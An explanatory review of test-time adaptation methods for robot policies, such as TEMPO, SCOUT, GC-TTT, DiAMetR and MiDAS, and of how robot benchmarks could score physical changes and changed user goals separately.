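Developers train many policies, like the CoinRun agent, as an actor with a critic, and usually discard the critic after training. *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation For Robot Policies* (Alfarra, Mazzaglia and colleagues, 2026) presents TEMPO, a method that keeps the critic. While the robot walks, TEMPO adjusts the actor to choose actions for which the frozen critic predicts a higher return, and it needs no rewards at test time.

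For a batch of B stored observations oᵢ, TEMPO maximises

(1/B) Σᵢ [ Q(oᵢ, aᵢ) + λH(Z(oᵢ, aᵢ)) ], where aᵢ = π(oᵢ).

Here π is the actor, and Z is the critic's prediction, which assigns a probability to each of a range of possible returns. Q is the mean of Z, H is the entropy of Z, and λ is the weight on entropy (0.5 in the main experiments). A simpler version, QMAX, leaves out the entropy term.

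A critic's predictions can be confident but wrong in unfamiliar conditions, and an actor that only maximises Q will choose actions that exploit those errors. The entropy term counteracts this by favouring actions with less certain predictions. In a simulation with a heavy load on rough ground, the critic's entropy fell from 1.15 to 1.05 under QMAX but rose to 1.41 under TEMPO.

TEMPO also chooses which observations to learn from. It gives each one a score of 1/(Q + ε), where Q is the predicted return and ε is a tiny constant, so moments with a low predicted return, such as a slip, score highest. The memory holds about 16,000 observations. Once it is full, a new observation replaces the lowest-scoring one if it scores higher. Every 128 steps, TEMPO draws about 2,000 observations, favouring high scores, and updates the actor once.

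Alfarra and colleagues trained a simulated Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, on flat ground, then tested it on a slippery floor, on rough terrain, with a weight on one calf and with a weight on the torso. TEMPO did best in all four tests. The table gives average returns for three of them. Without any of these changes, the return was 25.6.

| Change | No adaptation | QMAX | TEMPO |
|---|---|---|---|
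| 4 kg on a calf | 15.3 | 16.5 | 17.9 |
| 5 kg on a calf | 13.0 | 14.4 | 16.0 |
| 5 kg on the torso | 17.5 | 19.7 | 21.5 |
| 7.5 kg on the torso | 12.7 | 15.4 | 17.6 |
| Terrain varying by 7.5 cm | 14.0 | 16.6 | 18.0 |
| Terrain varying by 10 cm | 7.0 | 9.0 | 11.5 |

TEMPO recovered about a quarter to a half of the performance lost to each change. It also raised the return of a simulated humanoid with 5 kg on its torso from 10.0 to 18.5, although QMAX alone reached 17.4.

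A physical Go2 robot with weights on both left calves adapted for four minutes using only its own processor. Its average score for how closely its speed matched five different commands rose from 89.8 to 98.7 out of 150, and it improved on every command.

### What a frozen critic would do if the reward changed

None of these changes affects the reward. A robot with a weight on its leg should still move at the commanded speed without falling over. The critic may make predictions that are too high or too low, but it learned from a reward that still matches what the user wants. Alfarra and colleagues acknowledge that TEMPO depends on the critic staying reasonably informative under the shift.

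They did not test a change in the reward, so what would happen then is a matter of inference. Let J be the return under the trained reward and J′ the return under the intended one. If the critic is accurate, a small update changes the actor's parameters in roughly the direction that increases J, written ∇J. The effect on the intended return is then approximately

ΔJ′ ≈ η ∇J′ · ∇J,

where η is the step size. If both rewards call for similar changes, such as staying upright, the product is positive and the update helps the user anyway. If they call for opposite changes, it is negative, and adaptation makes the robot worse at what the user wants.

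Suppose a robot learned to touch any ball, but its user now wants it to touch only red ones, and a slippery floor has made it wander. The critic predicts a higher return for a blue ball that is nearer than the red one, so TEMPO would steer the robot towards the blue ball. The memory would make this mistake harder to correct because it would tend to discard the moments just before the robot touches the wrong ball, which have low scores. One step from the blue ball, the predicted return is 0.9 and the score is about 1.1, while a position 8 steps from the nearest ball scores about 2.3.

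A critic can also be wrong when the reward hasn't changed. In CoinRun, training the actor further on the critic's predictions would probably not have taught it to get the coin.

This argument doesn't apply to every change in what the user wants. The Go2's actor and critic both receive the commanded speed as an input, so a user who wants the robot to turn can command it to, and the critic's predictions will account for that. The danger arises when the user wants something the command can't express, such as for the robot to walk quietly past a sleeping child.

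Penalising the actor for moving too far from its original behaviour could limit the harm from a wrong critic. When Alfarra and colleagues added such a penalty to QMAX with 4 kg on a calf, the return fell from 16.8 without the penalty to 16.3 with the weakest penalty and 15.6 with the strongest, which was barely better than not adapting. The penalty would therefore also give up much of the benefit of adapting when the critic is right.

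### Learning from the outcome of an action

Suppose a robot tries to lift a bar by its middle and the right end drops. The bar must be heavier on the right, so the robot should move its grip that way. A reward that only records failure would be the same whichever end dropped.

Li, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Scouting the Dynamics Gap*, use this richer information in a method called SCOUT. The robot keeps a *belief*, a list of numbers q that represents hidden physical properties. Both its policy and a model that predicts the outcomes of actions take q as input. After each attempt, the program adjusts q to reduce the prediction error over the T attempts so far,

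L(q) = (1/T) Σₜ ‖f(q, aₜ, oₜ) − E(oₜ₊₁)‖².

Here f predicts the outcome of action aₜ from observation oₜ, and E encodes what the robot observed afterwards. Only q changes at test time, so the robot can't forget its earlier skills.

A better prediction doesn't automatically lead to a better action, so training has to teach the policy to use the prediction. In simulation, the program updates q using a history of attempts that includes mistakes. It then trains the networks so that, given the updated q, the policy imitates the correct action, which the simulator provides.

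One test used doors that look the same but may open in any of four ways. SCOUT fully opened 97% of them within 20 steps. A similar policy that received the history of attempts as input but made no updates at test time opened 68%. On a physical bar with a hidden centre of mass, SCOUT needed an average of 1.8 to 2.7 attempts to pick it up, depending on where the weight was, compared with 3.0 to 3.6 without adaptation.

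SCOUT did less well with physical properties outside the ranges it had trained on. In simulation, it needed 2.25 attempts to pick up a bar when the centre of mass was within the training range and 4.56 when it was outside. A policy that didn't adapt, but had trained on the full range, needed 4.96. When sliding a brick, SCOUT needed only slightly more attempts with unfamiliar friction (3.36) than with familiar friction (3.14).

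Li and colleagues tested only physical uncertainties, and the formula for L(q) suggests why SCOUT couldn't detect a new reward. Suppose the user wants the robot to stop touching the right end of the bar because the paint there is wet. If the robot grips that end and the bar moves as predicted, there is no error to learn from, so neither the belief nor the next action changes.

### Specialising in the stated goal

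GC-TTT, the method from Bagatella and colleagues that fine-tunes a policy on old training data during an episode, uses neither new outcomes nor new rewards. It selects the data for the current state and the stated goal g with two filters:

1. It keeps stretches of recorded experience that began within a small distance of the current state.
2. For each stretch, with states s₁ to s_H, it estimates the return for the stated goal if the current policy took over at the end:

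V̂ = R(s₁, g) + γR(s₂, g) + … + γᴴ⁻²R(s_{H−1}, g) + γᴴ⁻¹V(s_H, g).

R is the reward, which is 0 when the goal is reached and −1 otherwise, and V is the critic's estimate of the return from the last state. The program keeps only stretches whose estimates exceed a chosen percentile. With γ = 0.98, a stretch that reaches the goal after 10 steps has an estimate of about −9.1. A 10-step stretch that ends 50 steps from the goal has an estimate of about −35.1, so it ranks lower.

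After fine-tuning (200 gradient steps in one experiment), the policy acts for a while. The program then restores the original weights and starts again from the new state. The resets prevent errors from building up over successive updates.

Both filters matter, since in two mazes random data didn't help and either filter alone helped only a little. GC-TTT raised the average success rate of GC-IQL, a standard offline method, from 39% to 61%. But nearly all the gains reported for GC-TTT came from mazes. On the only manipulation task, moving a cube, success changed from 5% to 8%, from 74% to 75% and from 73% to 71% for the three policies tested. The case for using it on robot arms is therefore still weak.

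Because g appears in both R and V, a newly stated goal changes which experience GC-TTT selects. GC-TTT can therefore respond to a reward shift that the user expresses as a new goal, but it treats that goal as correct and complete. If g is a position and the user also cares about colour, the selection rule cannot detect the omission. Counterfactual action guidance has a similar limit, since it can amplify an instruction but cannot add missing information.

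GC-TTT may also fail to cope with a physical change, because it doesn't train on what happens during the test. If the floor had become slippery, it would still be learning from recordings made on a dry floor.

### Detecting a new reward by trial and error

*Meta-reinforcement learning*, an older line of research, does give the robot rewards at test time. It trains a policy on many related tasks so that the policy can work out a new one within a few episodes. *Distributionally Adaptive Meta Reinforcement Learning* (Ajay, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) studies what happens when the new task lies outside the training range.

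In one test, a simulated four-legged robot had to find a target it couldn't see, and it received a reward of 1 only when it got close. The training targets lay within 0.5 units of the centre, but some test targets were up to 0.7 units away. A policy that has learned to search only the smaller area may never find the targets outside it.

Their method, DiAMetR, prepares several policies for different amounts of shift. Each policy π minimises

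the maximum over q of E[regret of π on tasks drawn from q], subject to D(p‖q) ≤ ε.

Here p is the distribution of training tasks, q is a possible distribution of test tasks, and D measures how far apart they are. Setting ε = 0 prepares the policy only for the training tasks, and larger values prepare it for larger shifts. A generative model creates tasks that training did not include by generating new rewards, such as rewards for reaching more distant targets.

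Preparing for the largest shift isn't always best, because searching a wider area takes longer. In a simplified version of the problem, the regret for a target is 1 divided by the probability that the search finds it in a given episode. A search with a 10% chance of finding the target has a regret of 10, and one that never reaches it has infinite regret. Widening the search lowers the regret for distant targets but raises it for nearby ones.

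At test time, DiAMetR tries its policies over 250 rounds, increasingly favouring those that earn more reward. It matched or outperformed three earlier methods given the same number of rounds for fine-tuning, and its lead grew with the size of the shift. It also handled changes in physics in a task where wind pushed the robot off course.

The hidden targets are a reward shift, because the robot can learn where the target is only from the reward. In most of the tasks, though, 250 rounds meant 500 episodes, and few people would rate 500 attempts to fetch a mug. Training also prepares the policies only for particular kinds of change. If every invented reward depended only on position, none would cover a user's preference about colour, however large ε was.

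### One demonstration and a success signal

In MiDAS, the method from Kowshik and colleagues, π0.5 first learns to imitate a single demonstration of the task. The robot then practises, receiving a penalty at every step until it succeeds, while a small added network learns to correct π0.5's actions.

On ten long tasks in the LIBERO simulator, π0.5 never succeeded without a demonstration. Practice alone left success at zero because the robot never came across the reward. Imitating one demonstration raised average success to 33.5%, and practice then raised it to 91.2%. Imitating five demonstrations without practice reached only 78.1%. On two tasks with a physical two-armed robot, success rose from 33.5% after imitation to 73.5% after five to six hours of practice.

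The researchers then changed the simulated scenes or instructions without training the policy further. They tested different changes on different tasks, so the table also gives the success rate on the same tasks before each change.

| Change | Tasks | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrased instruction | 10 | 91.2% | 90.2% |
| New colours, textures or sizes | 5 | 88.7% | 82.0% |
| Objects moved by up to 5 cm | 3 | 85.8% | 63.6% |
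| Objects moved by up to 10 cm | 3 | 85.8% | 35.6% |
| Objects moved by up to 20 cm | 3 | 85.8% | 14.2% |
| Objects with a different shape | 4 | 92.5% | 29.0% |
| Target replaced with another kind of object | 1 | 98.7% | 2.0% |
| Two objects swapped | 5 | 88.7% | 0% |

More practice partly restored the success rate lost when objects were moved. The robot practised two tasks with objects moved by up to 5 cm, then 10 cm, then 20 cm, without new demonstrations. Average success at 10 cm rose from 18.3% to 52.0%, compared with 72.3% for a policy that had imitated 50 demonstrations. Success rose from 22.7% to 75.3% for putting two moka pots on a stove, but only from 14.0% to 28.7% for putting soup and tomato sauce in a basket.

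This practice worked because the success signal still matched the task. If the user had wanted butter in the basket instead, the old signal would have kept rewarding the policy for putting soup there. A new demonstration or a corrected signal could reveal the change, but either would have to come from someone who knows what the user now wants.

### Signals compared

The last column of the table follows from what each method receives at test time. Of the five methods, only DiAMetR was tested with a changed reward that it had to discover.

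| Method | Signal used to adapt | Shifts tested | Could it detect a changed reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEMPO | Returns predicted by a frozen critic | Friction, terrain, weight on a calf or the torso | No |
| SCOUT | Errors in predicting the outcomes of actions | Hidden weight distribution, friction, ways of opening or turning objects | No |
| GC-TTT | Current state, stated goal and old recordings | None | No, but it can follow a newly stated goal |
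| DiAMetR | Rewards earned during the test | Hidden target location, wind | Yes, if the rewards express what the user wants |
| MiDAS | One demonstration, then a success signal during practice | Wording, appearance, position, shape, swapped or replaced objects | Only through a new demonstration or an updated success signal |

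## How should a benchmark test for both kinds of shift?

Suppose a benchmark has 90 tests in which the user still wants what the policy learned to do, and 10 in which the user wants something else. A policy that always pursues the old goal perfectly scores 90%, while one that passes 85% of each kind of test scores 85%. The benchmark therefore ranks a policy that never responds to a new goal above one that usually does.

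Two separate scores would prevent this. The policy stuck on the old goal would get 100% on tests that leave the reward unchanged and 0% on tests that change it, while the other policy would get 85% on both. A single score depends heavily on the mix of tests. The stuck policy scores higher whenever fewer than 15% of the tests change the reward, but its score would fall to 50% if half of them did.

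Kirk and colleagues recommend that researchers testing any kind of generalisation report separate scores for several test sets, divided first by what varies, because methods may rank differently on a leaderboard than on a real problem.

### STAR-Gen's robot trials

Real benchmarks can have a mix much like this example's. Gao and colleagues tested policies in more than 1,600 trials on physical robots, covering 14 of STAR-Gen's 22 axes. Their first case study used Bridge V2, a public dataset of robot demonstrations. They rebuilt one of its sink scenes and chose four base tasks: put a carrot on a plate, put a knife on a plate, flip a pot upright, and put a plate in the sink. The carrot and knife tasks start from the same scene, as do the pot and plate tasks, so the image alone doesn't determine which task a policy should do.

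The tasks also differ in how closely they resemble the dataset. Without extra training, the OpenVLA model put the carrot or knife on the plate fairly reliably, but it rarely flipped the pot and never put the plate in the sink. Gao and colleagues added 10 to 50 demonstrations of each task to the training data so that later failures would mostly reflect the change under test. They also compared the camera image with the demonstrations from time to time and corrected accidental differences.

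They then made 55 altered versions of the tasks, covering 13 axes, and ran three models five times on each original and altered version, for a total of 885 trials. All three models struggled with most axes. When the camera moved, they succeeded in 8 of 60 trials, compared with 51 of 60 on the original tasks. More robot data helped with some changes, raising OpenVLA's average success from 22% to 48% on changes that affected both the image and the movements needed.

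Gao and colleagues publish the counts for every condition, so we can divide their results by whether the goal changed, though they don't do so themselves. In 8 of the 55 altered versions, a different outcome counts as success. Four of these give a new instruction in the old scene, such as "rotate knife clockwise", and four replace an object and name the new one in the instruction. A robot that did the old tasks perfectly but could do no others would score 85%.

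| Model | Original tasks (20 trials) | Altered, same condition for success (235 trials) | Altered, new condition for success (40 trials) | All altered versions (275 trials) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 70% | 35% | 25% | 34% |
| MiniVLA | 95% | 37% | 25% | 35% |
| π0 | 90% | 49% | 18% | 44% |

π0 has a clear overall lead, but all of it comes from tests in which the old goal still applied. With a new condition for success, π0 had the fewest successes. The gap is only three trials out of 40, so it doesn't show that π0 is worse at new goals, but nothing here suggests that it is better.

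Successes are also spread unevenly across the 40 trials. Across the three models, "put carrot in sink" accounts for 13 of the 27 successes. On the other three new instructions in old scenes, the models succeeded in 3 of 45 trials. The tables count only successes, so they don't show whether the robot put the knife on the plate as usual or just failed to rotate it.

One condition is hard to classify. Gao and colleagues replaced the plate with a red bowl but kept the instruction "put plate in sink", and treated this as a change in the object's shape. π0 succeeded all five times. Putting the bowl in the sink is right if the user wants the dishes there, but not if the user wants a plate there.

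Five trials are also too few to measure success in any single condition reliably. A policy whose true success rate is 55% will succeed five times out of five about 5% of the time. The second case study, which used the two-armed robot ALOHA 2 on tasks such as folding a dress, had even fewer trials per condition. It tested three models on 17 base tasks and 68 altered versions in 390 trials, or about 1.5 per model and condition. Gemini Robotics On-Device did best, and it could handle instructions in a new language when the other models almost always failed. These tests varied lighting, backgrounds, wording, and objects' positions and shapes, none of which changes what the user wants.

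### Matched tests

If the tests with new goals also use harder scenes, either change could cause a low score. Matched tests avoid this by changing only the intended reward or only the scene.

The two-ball example shows why a benchmark should test both kinds of shift. The far ball is always red, the near ball is red or blue, and the instruction is either "go to the nearest ball" or "go to the nearest red ball", which gives four tests. A policy that ignores the instruction and always goes to the nearest ball passes three of them, as does one that always goes to the nearest red ball. Scoring the tests in pairs, with credit only if the policy gets both right, makes this failure clearer because each policy's score drops from three-quarters to half.

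| Held fixed | Changed | Should the agent switch balls? | Always goes to the nearest ball | Always goes to the nearest red ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near ball is blue | Instruction | Yes | Fails | Fails |
| "Nearest ball" | Near ball's colour | No | Passes | Fails |
| "Nearest red ball" | Near ball's colour | Yes | Fails | Passes |

Only the pair with a fixed scene catches both policies. A policy that ignores the instruction and chooses at random can still pass that pair by luck. If it goes to the near ball with probability p, it passes both tests with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 25%.

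LIBERO-PRO's changes to positions and to the task could already be used to build such pairs. *APT* (2026) points out that replaying a movement from training fails in both cases. A benchmark also needs tests where the old movement is still right, such as harmless recolouring. Otherwise, a policy could do well by changing its movement whenever anything changes.

*Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) similarly crosses layouts with instructions. Some instructions identify an object by position (top or bottom) and others by colour (red or blue). GR00T-N1.6 chose correctly 100% of the time with positions and 5% with colours, an average of 52.5%. A guessing policy would have nearly the same average, but it would get about half of each kind right. GR00T-N1.6 was reliably wrong with colours because it had learned to respond to "red" with a particular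 movement, such as moving down, without checking where the red object was.

### Recording what the robot did instead

A benchmark can give more information about a failure by recording which object the robot approached, which it touched and where it put the object. LIBERO-CF does part of this by scoring separately whether the robot touches the requested object and whether it completes the old task.

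*InstructMove* (2026) similarly gives different instructions in the same scene and scores each stage of the attempt, which separates choosing the wrong target from poor control. *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* (2026) also scores execution and instruction-following separately. It retrains models in increasingly randomised scenes to test whether they follow instructions better once object positions are no longer predictable.

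Even the location of a failure can have two explanations. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) moved the requested object and put another in its old place. Five models nearly always closed the gripper at the old place. They might have gone there because the scene triggered its usual task, or because they associated the object's name with that spot. A further test changed the instruction so that these explanations predicted different places. OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA went to the location of the scene's usual task. Models in the π family went where the newly requested object had been in training. The success rate would have been low in both cases, so it could not have distinguished them.

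### Controls

A benchmark can't measure whether a policy follows instructions if the policy can succeed without them. *LangForce* (2026) trained a model on images alone, and it averaged 44.6% on 24 tasks from the RoboCasa benchmark. A model that also received instructions averaged 47.8%, so understanding the instructions can account for at most a few points of its score.

A different control tests whether the instruction has any effect. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) kept the scene fixed and replaced the instruction with a request for another visible object, an arbitrary noun or an unrelated sentence. When the instruction named another object, every policy still picked up the original one most of the time. Changing the instruction did affect how well the policies performed, though, so they weren't ignoring it.

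Removing the familiar object, as Fang and colleagues did in LIBERO-CF, tests whether that object was drawing the robot away from the new goal. If the robot still fails, it may lack the skill or may not understand the request. Asking for the same movement in familiar words would help tell these apart.

### What each method receives

A benchmark can test two methods on the same tasks under different rules. For example, when users give the same instruction but want different balls, the 50% ceiling applies to a policy that receives only the instruction, but not to one that can also ask a question. If we compared only their success rates, we would credit the second method with an advantage that came from being allowed to ask.

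A benchmark should report which instructions, demonstrations, answers to questions, rewards during the test and images of the test scene each method received. It should also report whether the developers knew what would change. Developers who knew that colour would change could have randomised it in training. Kirk and colleagues warn that small differences in protocol can favour one method over another, and ask researchers to state exactly which protocol they used.

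They also discuss the *Principle of Unchanged Optimality*, which they credit to Irpan and Song. It requires that a single policy could act optimally in every training and test context, given what it observes. They note that this is often difficult or impossible to verify when rewards vary. At a minimum, if two tests give the policy identical inputs, some action must be right in both. The tests with two users who say "go to the ball" break this condition. Such tests are still useful for methods that can ask questions, but a benchmark shouldn't count the unavoidable errors against methods that can't.

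Sharma, Sun and colleagues (2026) show in *World-Gymnast* how much access to the test scene can matter. They train a vision-language-action model by reinforcement learning inside a video-generating world model, with GPT-4o judging whether each generated attempt succeeded. When they trained a policy from the opening images and instructions of the test scenes, its success at closing a drawer with a physical arm rose from 62% to 100%, but its performance on other tasks generally got worse. A benchmark for adaptation should therefore retest the old tasks as well as the new one.

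### Severity and cost

A benchmark should test each change at several settings, because a policy may cope with a slightly darker table and fail on a black one. Kirk and colleagues explain how to grade the difficulty of these settings. Suppose training varies friction between 0.5 and 1 while gravity stays at 1, and varies gravity between 0.5 and 1 while friction stays at 1. A test with both at 0.5 combines familiar values in a new way. A test with friction at 1.1 and gravity at 1.5 is harder because both values are outside the training range. Categories such as colours have no natural order, and Kirk and colleagues expect unseen categories to be the hardest.

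Grading requires an environment that lets researchers set each factor. In 21 of the 55 environments that Kirk and colleagues surveyed, a random seed determines at least part of the scene. If the seed determines everything, researchers can vary how many levels a policy trains on, but they can't easily test colour alone. Kirk and colleagues recommend combining random generation, for variety, with direct control over the factors of interest.

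Gao and colleagues didn't measure how severe their changes were, though they suggest comparing images, instructions or movements numerically. For a reward shift, the return a policy loses by pursuing the old goal is a more direct measure. A policy that goes to the far red ball loses 0.299 if the user accepts any ball, but only 0.153 if the user values a blue ball at 80% of a red one. Moving the balls would also change the loss, even if the user's wishes stayed the same.

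For adaptation methods, a benchmark should plot success against the user time, robot time and computing required. If one method reaches 90% after ten two-minute demonstrations and another reaches 80% after the user answers a ten-second question, the first scores higher, but few people would spend 20 minutes teaching a robot to fetch one mug. Computing time can also be long, as in Sharma and colleagues' training runs, which took one to two days on four high-end processors. Some tests should include instructions that are already clear, to check whether a method asks unnecessary questions.

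### What OGBench measures

The best-known benchmarks for goal-conditioned reinforcement learning mostly test things other than these two kinds of shift. *OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) provides 85 datasets for learning from fixed recordings in mazes, manipulation tasks and a drawing game. They test whether a method can join parts of different recordings into a new route, plan over thousands of steps, handle chance events and learn from images.

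Each task has five test goals, with small random variations in the start and goal. Testing several goals matters because it can change which method scores higher. In a large maze from an older benchmark with one test goal, the method GCIQL beat QRL 64% to 37% on one dataset and 55% to 38% on another. With five goals in the same maze, QRL won 75% to 34%. The training data also differed, so the number of goals may not explain the whole reversal.

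OGBench tests one kind of reward shift, because a new goal changes the reward. But the user states that goal as a full state of the environment. Some goals require combinations that are rare or absent in the recordings, as in a puzzle with over 16 million possible button settings. OGBench doesn't test new colours or distractors, or cases where the user wants something the goal doesn't express.

In the image-based mazes, recolouring the walls would be a fairer test than recolouring the floor, because the floor's colours show the agent where it is and changing them would remove information it needs. OGBench also offers a version in which the goal includes only the features that determine success, such as the agent's position in a maze. Comparing a method's results on this version and the full one could show how much performance it loses by having to work out which features of a goal matter.

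### Distractors from an image editor

Editing a photograph of a kitchen is easier than rearranging the kitchen. Sharma and colleagues used Nano Banana, Google's image editor, to add objects to the opening images of robot tasks. They told it to leave everything already there unchanged and in place, keep the robot's arm visible and keep the task achievable. One policy started a tenth of its training episodes from edited images. On the original tasks, run inside the world model, it succeeded 78% of the time, compared with 74% for the policy trained without edited images and 58% for the policy before reinforcement learning. The four-point gain is about as large as the uncertainty in the two scores. In an edited scene where the task was to put the blue cup on the plate, the policy without reinforcement learning took the wrong cup.

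Sharma and colleagues don't describe any check that the editor followed its instructions. If the editor added a second blue cup, the request would become ambiguous, and GPT-4o might reward the robot for moving either one. If it put an object in front of the carrot, the goal would stay the same, but the robot would need a new route. Both edits could still count as "achievable".

Researchers could check the edits in several ways:

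- Compare the two images outside the area of the new object, to find anything the editor moved or altered.
- Ask people to point to the object that the instruction names, before and after the edit, and discard scenes where their choice changes.
- Rebuild a sample of the scenes in a simulator or on a table and replay the original movement. If it still works, the new object isn't in the way.
- Have the editor process some images without adding anything. If success falls, the editing itself is disturbing the policy.

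People can estimate an upper limit on the share of bad edits by checking a random sample. If they inspect 100 scenes and find no problems, the true share is probably below about 3%, at the 95% confidence level.

These checks will matter more as models take over the design of benchmarks. Gao and colleagues demonstrated a vision-language model that proposes changes to a task and writes the commands for an image editor. They argue, correctly, that human designers introduce bias and need a lot of effort to build thorough tests. But a model can also treat a new colour as harmless without information about what the user wants.

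### When an average is good enough

There is a reasonable case for broad averages. They combine many trials, so they are less noisy than scores for single conditions, and a method that improves on many kinds of test is probably better in general. If the mix of tests matches the mix in use, the average is also what a buyer should care about. For a policy that succeeds at a rate s when the goal is unchanged and r when it is new, the expected success rate is

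(1 − p)s + pr,

where p is the share of situations with a new goal. If p really is 10%, the policy that always pursues the old goal does succeed more often than its rival, by 90% to 85%.

But p varies between homes, and a reader who has s and r can work out the average for any p. Some errors are also worse than others. In 100 situations, the stuck policy makes 10 errors, all on new goals, where it does something the user didn't ask for. The other policy makes 13.5 errors on old goals and 1.5 on new ones. If an error on a new goal is twice as bad as one on an old goal, the weighted totals are 20 for the stuck policy and 16.5 for the other, which makes the other policy the better choice.

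A stronger objection is that trials on physical robots take up staff time and wear out hardware, which Gao and colleagues give as their reason for testing only some of their axes. A benchmark that already includes both kinds of test, as the Bridge V2 study did, can report separate scores without extra trials, but the score for the smaller group of trials will be noisy. If 100 trials are split 90 to 10, the standard error for the group of 10 can be as high as 16 percentage points. An even split lowers the maximum to 7 for each group.

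A benchmark can test many more combinations in simulation and run physical trials on only a sample of them. Sharma and colleagues first test policies in their world model, then run 50 trials per task on an automated physical setup. Gao and colleagues suggest giving low priority to purely visual changes, apart from camera position, because policies already handle them better than changes that require new movements. They would also drop tests of unusual wording for robots that receive only a fixed set of commands. Even those robots should be tested on new commands in familiar scenes, and these tests are among the easiest to run because the commands can all use the same table arrangement.
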